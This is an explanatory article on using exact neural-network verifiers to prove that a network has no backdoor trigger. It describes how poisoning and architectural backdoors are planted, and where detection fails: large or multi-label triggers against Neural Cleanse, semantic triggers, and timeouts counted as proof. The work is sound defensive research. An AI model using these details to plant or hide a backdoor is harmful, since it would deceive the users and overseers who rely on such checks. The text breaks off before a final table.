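# Exact Verification as a Check for Backdoors in Neural Networks

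## What is a backdoor, and what does an exact verifier do?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that changes the network's output when an input contains a trigger, which is a pattern or alteration the attacker has chosen. The network behaves normally on other inputs, so its accuracy on ordinary test data does not reveal the backdoor. Exact verification is a set of computer science techniques for settling questions about a network by proof. Given a network, a property, and enough time, a solver either proves that every input in some set has the property or returns an input that lacks it. If a solver could prove that a network has no trigger, users would have much less need to trust whoever trained it.

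That trust matters because many people use networks they did not train. Training is expensive, so a user may send a design and some data to a company and get back the finished weights, or may download a trained network and adapt it. Either way, the user has a very long list of numbers, and usually checks the network by running it on examples set aside for testing.

Most research on verifying the absence of backdoors concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$, here a list of pixel values, and computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each possible label $k$. Its answer is the label with the highest score. The network computes these scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, and every layer but the last then passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for "rectified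 linear unit") that function is $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Layer $i$ therefore computes

$$v_i = \max(0,\; W_i v_{i-1} + b_i),$$

with the maximum taken entry by entry. Without it, the whole chain of linear maps would collapse into a single linear map. The kink at zero gives the network its power, and it also makes proofs about the network hard.

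### Planting a backdoor

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers started with a network that recognized handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They copied a random share of the training images and added one bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, to the bottom right corner of each copy, which is dark in all the originals. They gave the copies a label they chose, added them to the training set and retrained the network. Planting a backdoor through the training data like this is called poisoning.

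The single-pixel experiments covered all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false target digit. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some runs fell slightly. On images with the pixel, the network failed to output the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. The attack still worked when stamped copies made up only 10% of the training data. A user who tested such a network on clean digits would have had no reason to reject it.

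Gu and colleagues implanted the rule without adding anything to the network, such as a second network to detect the pixel and a switch to override the first, because in their scenario the user fixes the design. Retraining alone found weights that handled both ordinary classification and the backdoor rule. They then repeated the attack on American traffic signs, using a yellow square, an image of a bomb or an image of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. Each of the three backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with its trigger as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

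Attackers can also plant a backdoor without poisoning. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes some who edit the weights directly and others who build the rule into the network's wiring. Backdoors in the wiring are the hardest to remove. In one experiment the paper reports, such a backdoor kept a success rate of 96.2% (the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label) after researchers reset all the weights and retrained on clean data, while an ordinary poisoned backdoor fell below 2%. The user of a verifier does not need to know which method the attacker used, because the verifier analyzes the function that the finished network computes. The user must, however, give it the whole network, including the wiring.

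The corner pixel is a fixed trigger, one pattern that works on many inputs. An input-specific trigger has to be computed afresh for each input. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) limit their method to fixed triggers, which put the same stamp in the same place on every image. They give a good reason to expect the general input-specific problem to be much harder. If the change can differ from image to image, the problem includes that of adversarial examples.

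An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the network get it wrong. It requires no tampering with the network, and Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". The alteration usually works only on the image it was made for. *VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) states the difference in a form that a solver can use: an adversarial attack succeeds if it fools the network on a single input, whereas a backdoor trigger has to send a set of inputs to the target label.

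In practice, a network can have triggers that nobody planted. Researchers have found single perturbations that fool honestly trained networks on many different images, and Pham and Sun generated working triggers for some networks that nobody had deliberately poisoned. A trigger found in a search is therefore evidence of a weakness but not, by itself, evidence of an attacker. A proof that no trigger exists would have to rule out accidental triggers too, which is more than a user worried about sabotage needs and perhaps impossible even for an honestly trained network.

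### Looking for the trigger

Before anyone tried to prove triggers absent, the obvious course was to hunt for them. Trigger inversion is a heuristic search, usually by gradients, for a pattern that acts as a trigger, and its best-known early form is Neural Cleanse. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut: a small patch suffices to push any image into the target label, while every other label needs a much larger change. For each label $t$ they searched for a mask $m$ (which pixels to overwrite) and a pattern $\Delta$ (what to write there) that minimize

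$$\sum_x \text{loss}\big(t,\, f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

The first term rewards patterns that send clean images to label $t$, and the second penalizes large masks. The search yields one candidate trigger per label, and a statistical test flags any label whose candidate is abnormally small. In their main experiments, the test flagged a label in all six backdoored networks and in none of the clean versions.

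Wang and colleagues reported several cases in which their method can fail to find a trigger. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, a trigger larger than 14 by 14 no longer stood out from the candidates for labels without a backdoor. The test also became unreliable when they planted backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 labels, because a shortcut is not an outlier when many labels have one. The basic method does not cover backdoors that act only on images of one class, though a modified search over pairs of labels caught the one they tried.

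Later experience is similar. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a large American research program in backdoor detection, reports that trigger inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of the program's rounds, but had trouble with several triggers for one label and with triggers that look like ordinary data. Each of these gaps could be patched as it appears, but a gradient search would still move downhill from some starting point and stop, possibly in the wrong place, and it would still look only for patterns of the form its designer had in mind. A search that finds no trigger therefore doesn't show that the network has no backdoor. Childress and colleagues note that there are even backdoors that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from clean weights.

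### Proving instead of searching

Exact verifiers grew up around adversarial examples, and the property they most often check is local robustness: no allowed change to one given input alters the network's label. Let $x$ be an image with correct label $c$, and allow each pixel to move by at most $\varepsilon$ while staying within the valid range from 0 to 1. In the formulation of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, the property is

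$$\forall x' \in [0,1]^m \text{ with } |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } j:\quad \arg\max_k f_k(x') = c.$$

A solver checks the property by searching for a counterexample, which is an $x'$ that obeys the constraints and for which some other label scores higher than $c$, so that $\max_{k \ne c} f_k(x') > f_c(x')$. If it finds one, anyone can confirm it by running the network on $x'$. If it proves that none exists, then (ties aside) the property holds for every image in the region. The proof does not cover images outside the region, or the region around a different $x$.

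Linear programming cannot handle the whole network directly because each ReLU computes $y = \max(0, z)$, which is not linear. The function has two linear pieces, $y = z$ when $z \ge 0$ and $y = 0$ when $z \le 0$. If we fix one piece for every ReLU, the network is linear over the inputs consistent with those choices, and linear programming can decide whether those inputs include a counterexample. With $n$ ReLUs there are up to $2^n$ combinations, and the methods differ mainly in how they avoid trying them all.

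Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built an SMT solver to verify ReLU networks. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver combines a logical search over cases with a specialized procedure for arithmetic. Theirs starts with values that may violate some of the ReLU equations and repairs them step by step. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to, and if one case leads to a contradiction, it backtracks and tries the other. They tested it on 45 prototype networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allows about $10^{90}$ combinations of cases, yet the solver proved several properties, including that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

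Mixed-integer programming puts the same choice into algebra. Suppose the input $z$ of a ReLU is known to lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. Tjeng and colleagues add a variable $a$ that may only be 0 or 1, and require

$$y \ge z,\qquad y \ge 0,\qquad y \le u\,a,\qquad y \le z - l(1-a).$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $y = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$. A general-purpose optimizer can then search over the zeros and ones. If the bounds show that $z$ never changes sign in the region, the ReLU is stable and needs no variable. In a small region, a large fraction of the ReLUs are stable, which let the three handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one digit classifier and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved the classifier robust on all the rest.

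The third approach is branch-and-bound. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that earlier exact methods are special cases of it. The solver computes bounds on the output over the whole region, using a method that is quick to run. If the bounds show whether the property being checked holds, the solver stops. Otherwise, it splits the region and repeats the process on each part, where the bounds are tighter.

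A toy network shows why splitting helps. Its input $x$ ranges from $-1$ to $1$, its two hidden units are $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and its output is their sum, which equals $|x|$ and so never exceeds 1. Suppose we want to prove that the output stays below 1.5. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic puts the sum between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. No single $x$ makes both units equal to 1, but interval arithmetic treats the units as independent. Splitting the input range at zero solves this. On the right half the second unit is 0, so the sum is at most 1, and on the left half the same holds with the units exchanged. The two halves cover the whole range, so the output always stays below 1.5. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes this combination of interval arithmetic and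 bisection as one simple complete algorithm. Modern tools use sharper bounds and often split on ReLUs instead of inputs.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. *Fast and Complete* (2020) observes that branch-and-bound is sound as long as its bounding method is sound on each part. Splitting makes it complete. Without splitting, only bound propagation remains, which pushes bounds through the network layer by layer. It is much faster and still sound, but with plain intervals it would have answered "unknown" on the toy network.

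The most recent annual competition for these tools gives some idea of how much the splitting helps. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, ran a gradient attack, then tried bound propagation from the same software library, and answered "unknown" if neither settled the problem.

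| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 |

SuperSimple came close to the winner at finding counterexamples but fell far behind at proving that there were none. Part of the gap is due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but a larger gap on proofs is to be expected because a proof has to account for every point, while a counterexample requires only one.

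"Sound" and "complete" describe algorithms, and the competition showed that tools can fall short of both in practice. α,β-CROWN left 209 problems unsolved. A complete verifier that runs out of time leaves a problem undecided, just as an incomplete one can, although its user can get more answers by running it longer. Ladner and colleagues also recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, including one case for the winner. Claimed proofs are harder to check than claimed counterexamples, and a longer-term goal they name is to require solvers to produce proofs that others can inspect.

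Exact verification is still attractive to anyone worried about backdoors, because testing cannot cover every possible trigger. A patch of 3 by 3 gray pixels, with 256 possible values each, can take about $5 \times 10^{21}$ forms at every position in an image, and a test suite can try only a tiny fraction of them. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) opens with Edsger Dijkstra's line that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". This limit is especially serious for backdoors, because an attacker can choose a pattern that the tester will not think of. If the absence of a trigger can be written as a query like the one for local robustness, a solver's proof would cover every patch of the stated size, including those that nobody thought to test.

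## How is "no trigger exists" written as a solver query?

A trigger has to work on many images at once, so its absence has a more complicated logical form than local robustness. Suppose the attacker may overwrite a fixed set $I$ of pixels, the patch. Let $x[I \mapsto t]$ be the image $x$ with the values $t$ stamped over those pixels, and let $y$ be the target label. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, defines a backdoor of this kind by the formula

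$$\exists\, t \in G^I \;\; \forall\, x \in A:\quad \arg\max_k f_k\big(x[I \mapsto t]\big) = y,$$

where $A$ is the set of inputs under consideration and $G$ is the set of values a pixel may take. The network has a backdoor if some filling of the patch sends every input in $A$ to the target label. It has none if every filling fails on at least one input:

$$\forall\, t \in G^I \;\; \exists\, x \in A:\quad \arg\max_k f_k\big(x[I \mapsto t]\big) \ne y.$$

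The order of the quantifiers matters. If "for all $x$" came before "there exists $t$" in the first formula, each image could have its own filling, and the formula would describe a network vulnerable to adversarial patches instead of one with a fixed trigger.

Solvers cannot take the formula as it stands. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the current version of the standard language for writing solver queries. A query in that language is satisfiable if some assignment of values to the networks' inputs makes all its assertions true, and the assertions may not contain quantifiers. Such a query can express local robustness, because the solver only has to look for one bad $x'$, but it cannot express "there is a $t$ such that for all $x$". *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) translates a much richer specification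 language into solver queries, but it also has to exclude specifications that alternate "exists" and "for all". In the system that *Vehicle* (2024) describes, a user who writes such a specification for the solver Marabou gets an error message.

### A sample in place of all inputs

The usual way around this is to replace $A$ with a finite sample of images $x_1, \dots, x_K$. "For all" over a finite list is just a long "and", so the property becomes

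$$\exists\, t:\quad \bigwedge_{i=1}^{K}\;\bigwedge_{k \ne y}\; f_y\big(x_i[I \mapsto t]\big) > f_k\big(x_i[I \mapsto t]\big).$$

The solver now works on $K$ copies of the network. In each copy, the pixels outside the patch are constants taken from a different sample image. The pixels inside the patch are variables shared by all the copies, so any value the solver tries for a patch pixel applies to every image at once. Each copy has its own ReLUs, which the solver handles by the methods already described.

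Until recently, the standard language allowed only one network with one input per query, so users who needed several copies of a network had to merge them into one large model file. Roy and colleagues object that nobody deploys the merged file and that merging keeps solvers from sharing bounds between copies. Their new version of the language lets a query declare two networks equal.

If no $t$ works on all $K$ images, then no $t$ works on all inputs in any larger set that contains them. If the solver finds a $t$, that patch works on all $K$ images but may fail on other inputs.

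### A two-pixel example

Consider a network with two input pixels, each between 0 and 1. The attacker controls the patch pixel $t$ but not the image pixel $x$. Let $g$ be the score of the target label minus the score of the only other label:

$$g(x,t) = 2\max(0,\, t - 0.5) \;-\; \max(0,\, x - t) \;-\; 0.4.$$

The target label wins when $g > 0$. A bright patch raises $g$, and a patch darker than the image pixel lowers it. With the sample images $x = 0.2$ and $x = 0.9$, the query looks like this in the new standard language (without its version line):

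```
(declare-network net_a
  (declare-input P real [2])
  (declare-output G real [1]))
(declare-network net_b
  (equal-to net_a)
  (declare-input Q real [2])
  (declare-output H real [1]))

(assert (>= P[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= P[0] 1.0))
(assert (== P[0] Q[0]))   ; both copies share the patch pixel
(assert (== P[1] 0.2))    ; first sample image
(assert (== Q[1] 0.9))    ; second sample image
(assert (> G[0] 0.0))     ; the target wins in both copies
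(assert (> H[0] 0.0))
```

A solver can settle this by splitting on the ReLUs. If $t \le 0.5$, the first ReLU is zero and $g$ is at most $-0.4$ in both copies, so this case contains no trigger. If $t > 0.5$, the second ReLU is zero in the copy for $x = 0.2$, which leaves $g = 2t - 1.4$. That is positive when $t > 0.7$. In the copy for $x = 0.9$, as long as $t \le 0.9$,

$$g = 2(t - 0.5) - (0.9 - t) - 0.4 = 3t - 2.3,$$

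which is positive when $t$ exceeds about 0.767. Values of $t$ above 0.9 work as well. Any $t$ above about 0.767 therefore solves the query, and the solver might return $t = 0.78$, for which $g$ is 0.16 on the first image and 0.04 on the second.

This patch is not a trigger for every image. At $x = 1$ it gives $g = 0.56 - 0.22 - 0.4 = -0.06$, so the network does not predict the target class. For any $t$ above 0.5, $g$ is smallest at $x = 1$, where it equals $3t - 2.4$, so a trigger that works for every $x$ needs $t > 0.8$.

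A second query can expose the failure by fixing $t$ at 0.78 and looking for an $x$ with $g \le 0$, which is an ordinary problem with one copy of the network. The solver could return any $x$ from 0.94 upward. If it returns $x = 1$, adding that image to the sample and solving again gives a $t$ above 0.8, and a further check proves that this $t$ works for every $x$. For real images, "every $x$" includes random static that no camera would record, so Pham and Sun instead measure how often a candidate trigger succeeds on test images.

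If the constant is 1.1 instead of 0.4, $g$ is at most $-0.1$ for every $x$ and $t$, because its first term is at most 1. The query then has no solution even with a single sample image, so the network has no trigger at this pixel.

### Size, position, label and misses

The set $I$ fixes the size, shape and position of the patch, and $y$ fixes the target label. Existing tools run a separate query for each position and label, although a solver could in principle treat the position as another unknown. A 3-by-3-pixel patch has 676 possible positions in a 28-by-28 image, so ten labels require 6,760 queries. Many of these queries end early, because Pham and Sun drop a position as soon as they find one image that no choice of pixel values in the patch can move to the target label.

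For triggers of unusual shape, Pham and Sun suggest using a square large enough to cover the trigger, and they say the method stays sound. This is correct for the formula over all possible images, and also when no filling of the square works on some single sample image. It can fail when each sample image has a filling that works but no single filling works on all of them. The square forces every pixel it covers to take the same value in every image, whereas a smaller trigger leaves each image's own pixels around it unchanged. Suppose the network outputs the target label when a trigger pixel is bright and two other pixels match each other. In one sample image both of those pixels are dark, and in the other both are light, so brightening the trigger pixel alone works on both images. A square that also covers one of the matching pixels must give it the same value in both images, which breaks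 the match in at least one of them. The solver then correctly reports that no filling of the square works, even though the smaller trigger exists. Requiring only the pixels in the trigger's actual shape to be the same across images avoids the problem, provided the user knows the shape.

Solvers generally take the set $G$ of allowed pixel values to be all real numbers between 0 and 1. A proof that no trigger exists in this range also covers the 256 levels of an image file, but a trigger that the solver finds may use values between those levels. Wurm constructs a network with one patch pixel that may only be 0 or 1. Neither value is a trigger, but 0.5 is. Wurm suggests this may be why gradient searches, which also treat pixels as continuous, sometimes return "triggers" that nobody planted.

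For security, the number of misses a trigger is allowed matters more than any of these settings. Under the literal formula, a network has no backdoor if every patch fails on at least one image, however odd that image is. But a trigger could fail on many images and still satisfy an attacker. In the two-pixel network, for example, $t = 0.78$ works for every $x$ below 0.94. Pham and Sun therefore say that no trigger exists if no patch of the given shape, at any position, reaches a success rate of $\theta$ on the test set. Sun and colleagues instead set a number $k$ of test images that a trigger may miss.

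In a mixed-integer program, misses need one extra variable per image. Let $m_i$ be 0 or 1, let $M$ be a large constant, and require

$$f_y\big(x_i[I \mapsto t]\big) - f_k\big(x_i[I \mapsto t]\big) > -M\,m_i \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } k \ne y, \qquad \sum_i m_i \le k_{\max}.$$

Setting $m_i = 1$ releases image $i$ from the requirement, and the solver can do this for at most $k_{\max}$ images. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses binary variables similarly, to count the images that keep their correct label under a shared perturbation. It applies these variables to linear bounds on each copy of the network, not to the exact copies. The number of binary variables then depends on the number of images and labels, not on the size of the network, but the method is not complete.

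Sun and colleagues avoid the joint query. For one image, one patch position and one label, they have the solver find pixel values that produce that label, then stamp those values on the other test images. If too many of those images don't get the label, they exclude only those exact values and solve again. Once more than $k$ images have yielded no valid trigger at any position or for any label, they declare the network free of poisoning. Each query is smaller than the joint one, but the exclusions can go on forever. In the two-pixel network, the solver could answer the query for $x = 0.2$ with $t = 0.71$, then $0.711$, then $0.7111$, all of which fail at $x = 0.9$. A time limit stops the search, but in the published pseudocode, a search that runs out of time returns the same result as one that proves no values exist, and the main loop counts both toward declaring the network free of poisoning.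 A user who wants a proof would have to distinguish the two cases.

The solver's answers are exact only for the sampled images, so a claim about success rates on other images needs statistics. Pham and Sun draw random batches of $K$ images and try to prove for each batch that no single patch works on every image in it. If a trigger with success rate $\theta$ existed, it would work on a whole batch with probability at least $\theta^K$. For $\theta = 0.9$ and $K = 5$ this is about 0.59, so in the long run at most 41% of batches could be free of triggers. If the solver proves that significantly more than 41% are free of them, such a trigger is unlikely to exist. The test can be wrong, at error rates the user sets in advance, so its result is strong evidence but not a proof.

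Zeng and colleagues carry their results over to new images differently. Suppose that on $n$ random images, no allowed perturbation pushes the certified accuracy below $v$. Then with probability at least $1 - \xi$, the accuracy over the whole distribution is at least $v - s$ under any allowed perturbation, where $s$ solves

$$(1 + 4s)\ln(1 + 4s) - 4s = \frac{4}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\xi}.$$

At 90% confidence, $s$ is about 11.5 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 for 1,000. A backdoor that acts only on a very rare kind of image could affect a share of images smaller than $s$.

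### What local robustness can settle

An ordinary robustness check can sometimes rule out a fixed trigger by itself. If one image provably keeps its non-target label however the patch is filled, then no trigger at that position works on all inputs, and proving this takes only one copy of the network. If $k + 1$ sample images each pass this check, any trigger at that position fails on more than $k$ images in the sample. Different positions can be ruled out with different images.

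The check often fails, though, because adversarial examples are so common. For this reason Pham and Sun expect batches of one image to be useless in their method. To see what the joint query adds, take a second two-pixel network, in which the target wins when

$$g(x,t) = 0.1 - |x - t| > 0.$$

(This is still a ReLU network, since $|x - t| = \max(0, x - t) + \max(0, t - x)$.) The target wins when the patch pixel nearly matches the image pixel. No image is robust, because setting $t = x$ always works. But $x = 0.2$ needs a $t$ between 0.1 and 0.3, and $x = 0.9$ needs a $t$ above 0.8, so no fixed trigger works on both. A verifier that checks each image separately finds a successful patch for each and can never prove that no single patch works on both. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) makes the same point about perturbations of whole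 images. Robustness to all patches at every input would rule out fixed triggers, but it is a much stronger condition than the absence of a fixed trigger.

Joint reasoning takes more computation. Banerjee and Singh note that an exact mixed-integer encoding of $K$ runs can need $K$ times as many integer variables as the network has ReLUs. A network with 300 ReLUs and a sample of 100 images could need 30,000. They use a faster method that is sound but not complete. For two images, they compute a lower bound on the correct label's margin in each copy of the network, as a linear function of the shared perturbation. A linear program then finds the perturbation that minimizes the larger of the two bounds. If that minimum is not negative, at least one of the images keeps its label under every allowed perturbation. They adjust the bounds for both copies together to make them tight where the two images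 constrain each other.

### Which triggers can be written down

Every query so far depends on a formula for what the attacker does to an image. Some families of triggers have a simple one.

| Trigger family | What the query needs |
|---|---|
| Patch of known shape | Shared variables for the patch pixels |
| Faint pattern added to the whole image | A shared change to each pixel, with a limit on its size |
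| Blend of the image with a fixed pattern | Stamped pixel $= (1-\alpha)x + \alpha t$, with $t$ shared |
| Patch that works on one class only | Sample images from that class |
| Reflection or warp | A formula for the distortion, often hard to give |
| Semantic feature, such as a car of a rare color | A formal definition of the feature |
| Any input-specific trigger | A limit on the change, and separate variables for each image |

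A blend mixes a faint pattern $t$ into each image $x$, so the pixels that change differ from image to image even though the pattern is fixed. Pham and Sun point out that for a known weight $\alpha$, the formula $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha t$ is linear and should add little difficulty. If $\alpha$ is unknown but the sample images are constants, substituting $s = \alpha t$ and requiring $0 \le s \le \alpha$ for each pixel gives $(1-\alpha)x + s$, which is linear in the unknowns. The user still has to cap $\alpha$, since at $\alpha = 1$ the pattern replaces the whole image.

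For an attack on one source class, such as stop signs, the user draws the sample from that class alone. If the attacker wants any wrong label instead of a particular one, each copy adds an "or" over labels, which Pham and Sun expect to be harder to solve. Poisoning that leaves the training labels correct requires no change, because it affects how the attacker plants the backdoor, not what the trigger does to an image.

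Reflections and warps are harder to write as a query. Some attackers make a trigger look natural by adding a reflection like one in a window pane, and a query would have to specify where the reflection falls in each image. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats a trigger as any function from images to images, and notes that one can't always say in which measure of distance a spatial distortion is small. Without such a measure, the user has no obvious way to bound the solver's search. Triggers that cover the whole image also give the solver many more free pixels, and Pham and Sun expect the bounds to become too loose to prove much.

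Semantic triggers do not require the attacker to alter the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, planted a backdoor that made a network classify every review containing a certain name as positive. A name in a text is easy to specify once someone suspects it, but "contains a car of a rare color" requires a formal test for cars in arbitrary pixels, which is the kind of task people train neural networks to do. The target can be just as hard to specify. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also built a network that counts the faces in a photograph but identifies particular people when a trigger is present, and no single target label $y$ describes that behavior.

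When triggers can be general functions of the input, asking whether a backdoor exists becomes the same as asking about adversarial examples. Let the trigger be any function $\pi$ that keeps each image within some allowed distance of the original. A $\pi$ that sends every image to the target label exists exactly when every image has some allowed alteration that does so, because $\pi$ can pick that alteration for each image. Whether anyone planted a rule in the network no longer affects the answer. Pham and Sun consider the problem of verifying the absence of such triggers not yet clearly defined. A definition that distinguished backdoors from adversarial examples would have to limit how the attacker computes $\pi$, as well as how far $\pi$ moves an image.

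A proof that no trigger exists therefore covers only the family of triggers the user specified, with its shape, positions, values, labels and tolerated misses. In the network that outputs the target label when $|x - t| < 0.1$, a solver can prove that no fixed value of the patch pixel works on both sample images. But an attacker who copies the image pixel into the patch will still get the target label every time.

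## What have solvers proved and found so far?

Two studies from 2022 ran queries of this kind on very small trained networks. Sun and colleagues used exact solvers and found triggers, but reported no proof that a network had none. Pham and Sun used bounds that are sound but not complete and obtained hundreds of proofs, most of them for a weak version of the property. Research since then has mostly turned to the related problem of a single faint perturbation applied to many images.

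### Exact solvers on poisoned networks

Sun and colleagues built VPN, a tool that works with any exact verifier. They used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, for handwritten digits, and nnenum, another exact verifier, for traffic signs because Marabou could not handle those networks. They poisoned six networks using the BadNets method. Four classify digits, and a white square in the bottom right corner makes them output the label 7. The other two classify traffic signs, and a small Firefox logo at the top left makes them output "turn right". Each planted trigger worked on at least 98.9% of test images, and accuracy on clean images was between 92% and 98.7%.

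The solvers worked directly on only three of these six networks. Two are stacks of ten fully connected layers, with 10 neurons per layer in one and 20 in the other. The third is a traffic-sign network with 139,515 parameters. It is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters at every position in the image. The other three, also convolutional and with up to 746,138 parameters, served to test whether a trigger found on one network works on another.

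On the digits, VPN had 16 test images to work with and looked for patches of 3 by 3 pixels, with a limit of 1,800 seconds on the search for each combination of position and label. Sun and colleagues show four of the triggers it found, with these success rates:

| Trigger | 10-neuron network | 20-neuron network | Smaller convolutional | Larger convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from the 10-neuron network | 95.7% | 85.8% | 57.9% | 39.9% |
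| B, from the 10-neuron network | 96.7% | 94.0% | 74.5% | 68.6% |
| C, from the 10-neuron network | 96.7% | 93.7% | 64.4% | 80.1% |
| D, from the 20-neuron network | 97.3% | 94.7% | 70.2% | 81.1% |

Each trigger worked on 94.7% to 96.7% of the images when tested on the network it came from. The patches could differ from the planted white square in both position and pixel values. They worked less often on the convolutional networks, although the planted square itself worked on about 99% of images there.

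Sun and colleagues present this transfer as a way around the size limits of solvers. If a network is too large to verify, the user trains a small one on the same data, finds a trigger for it, and tries that trigger on the large one. On traffic signs, nnenum took 5,108 seconds (about 85 minutes) to find one trigger. With the trigger added, the network it was found in classified just over 30% of test images as "turn right", and a larger network with 494,251 parameters classified 60% that way. Both figures are far above chance, since there are 43 possible labels.

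However, the approach is useful only when the user has the training data, or some substitute for it, and the backdoor entered through that data. An attacker who edits the weights directly leaves the data clean, so a small network trained on it will not contain the backdoor. Proving that the small network has no trigger also does not prove that the large one has none. Sun and colleagues mention some ways to extend such a proof to the large network but do not try them.

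### What "poisoning free" would have meant

Marabou is exact, but VPN counts a timeout as proof and excludes failed candidates one point at a time, as the previous section explained. Neither problem could show up in the digit experiments, because Sun and colleagues set $k$, the number of images that a trigger may miss, to 15 out of 16. A patch then had to work on only one image, so any solution the solver found for an image ended the search, and the step that tries a candidate on the other images could not reject anything.

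Marabou therefore solved an ordinary adversarial-patch problem on one image. The success rates of around 95% came from testing the patch afterwards. They show that the backdoors were so broad that a patch computed from one image changed the network's output on nearly all the others. A user can't count on a backdoor being that broad. The traffic-sign trigger failed on almost 70% of the images, so with a tolerance of 10%, VPN would have had to reject it and continue excluding points one at a time.

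The same setting makes it almost impossible for VPN to declare a network free of poisoning. With $k = 15$, it does so only after finding no trigger on any of the 16 images. The published pseudocode, taken literally, can never reach this verdict, because it also tries each image's existing label, for which the image's own pixels are a valid solution. If an implementation skips that label, the verdict requires that no patch can change any of the images to any wrong label, which is a much stronger condition than the absence of a fixed trigger. Checking this could also take a very long time. On the 24-by-24 images that Sun and colleagues describe, a 3-by-3 patch has 484 positions. With nine wrong labels and 1,800 seconds for each combination of position and label, the worst case is about three months per image. They report no network that VPN declared free of poisoning.

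### Proofs for batches of images

In Pham and Sun's method, the solver may fail to reach an answer, but if it reports that a batch of images has no common trigger, it has proved it. For each patch position and each image, the method uses DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron between two linear functions of the previous layer, to derive linear conditions that any working patch must satisfy. The patch pixels are the same variables for every image, so an optimizer can check the conditions for all the images together. If the conditions contradict one another, no patch at that position works on the whole batch.

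If they don't, the optimizer returns a candidate patch, which may exist only because the bounds are loose. Pham and Sun test this patch on the real network. If it fails, they search numerically for one that works, and if that search also fails, they report "unknown" for that position.

They first applied this to 51 digit classifiers trained on clean data, taking each of the ten labels in turn as the target. For each of the 510 tasks, they took the first 100 test images, dropped those that the network misclassified or already gave the target label, and tried to prove that no single 3-by-3 patch makes the network give the target label to all the rest. They succeeded in 455 tasks, or 89%. Most of the networks were small, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, but the proofs also covered six larger ones, including three convolutional networks and one with 1,024 neurons per layer.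 The average time per label ranged from 14 seconds to nearly 6 hours for the small networks, and from under 6 minutes to just under 4 hours for the larger ones.

The figure of 455 is less reassuring than it looks, because a proof that no patch works on every image needs only one resistant image per position. A trigger that works on 99% of images would satisfy almost any attacker, but it would fail on at least one image in a random sample of 90 about 60% of the time. The verifier could then correctly prove that no patch works on all 90 images even though the network contains such a backdoor. Most of the backdoors that Sun and colleagues planted had success rates close to 99%.

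Pham and Sun's sequential test deals with this by using small batches. For a success rate of 0.9 and batches of five images, as the previous section explained, the solver has to prove clearly more than 41% of random batches free of triggers. The test determines how many batches are enough. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ lie 0.01 above and below the exact threshold, which is $1 - 0.9^5 = 0.4095$. After $n$ batches, of which the solver has proved $z$ free of triggers, compute

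$$R = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{z}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-z}.$$

This ratio compares how likely the results so far are under each of the two values. Each proof multiplies $R$ by about 0.9523, and each batch without a proof multiplies it by about 1.0345. With both error rates set at 1%, the test rules out the trigger once $R$ falls to $0.01/0.99$, and stops without a conclusion if $R$ rises to 99.

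Pham and Sun give the example of a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons each. For the label 0, the test stopped after 95 batches. By the formula, that is the smallest number that can suffice, so the solver must have proved all 95 free of triggers. The label 2 needed the most batches, 188, which works out to 133 with proofs and 55 without. Even there, the share of proofs was 71%, well above 41%.

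The test gets slower when the user wants to rule out weaker triggers or draws larger batches, because the share of batches that must be free of triggers goes up. Pham and Sun tried four settings on six networks. These are the average times per label for two of them:

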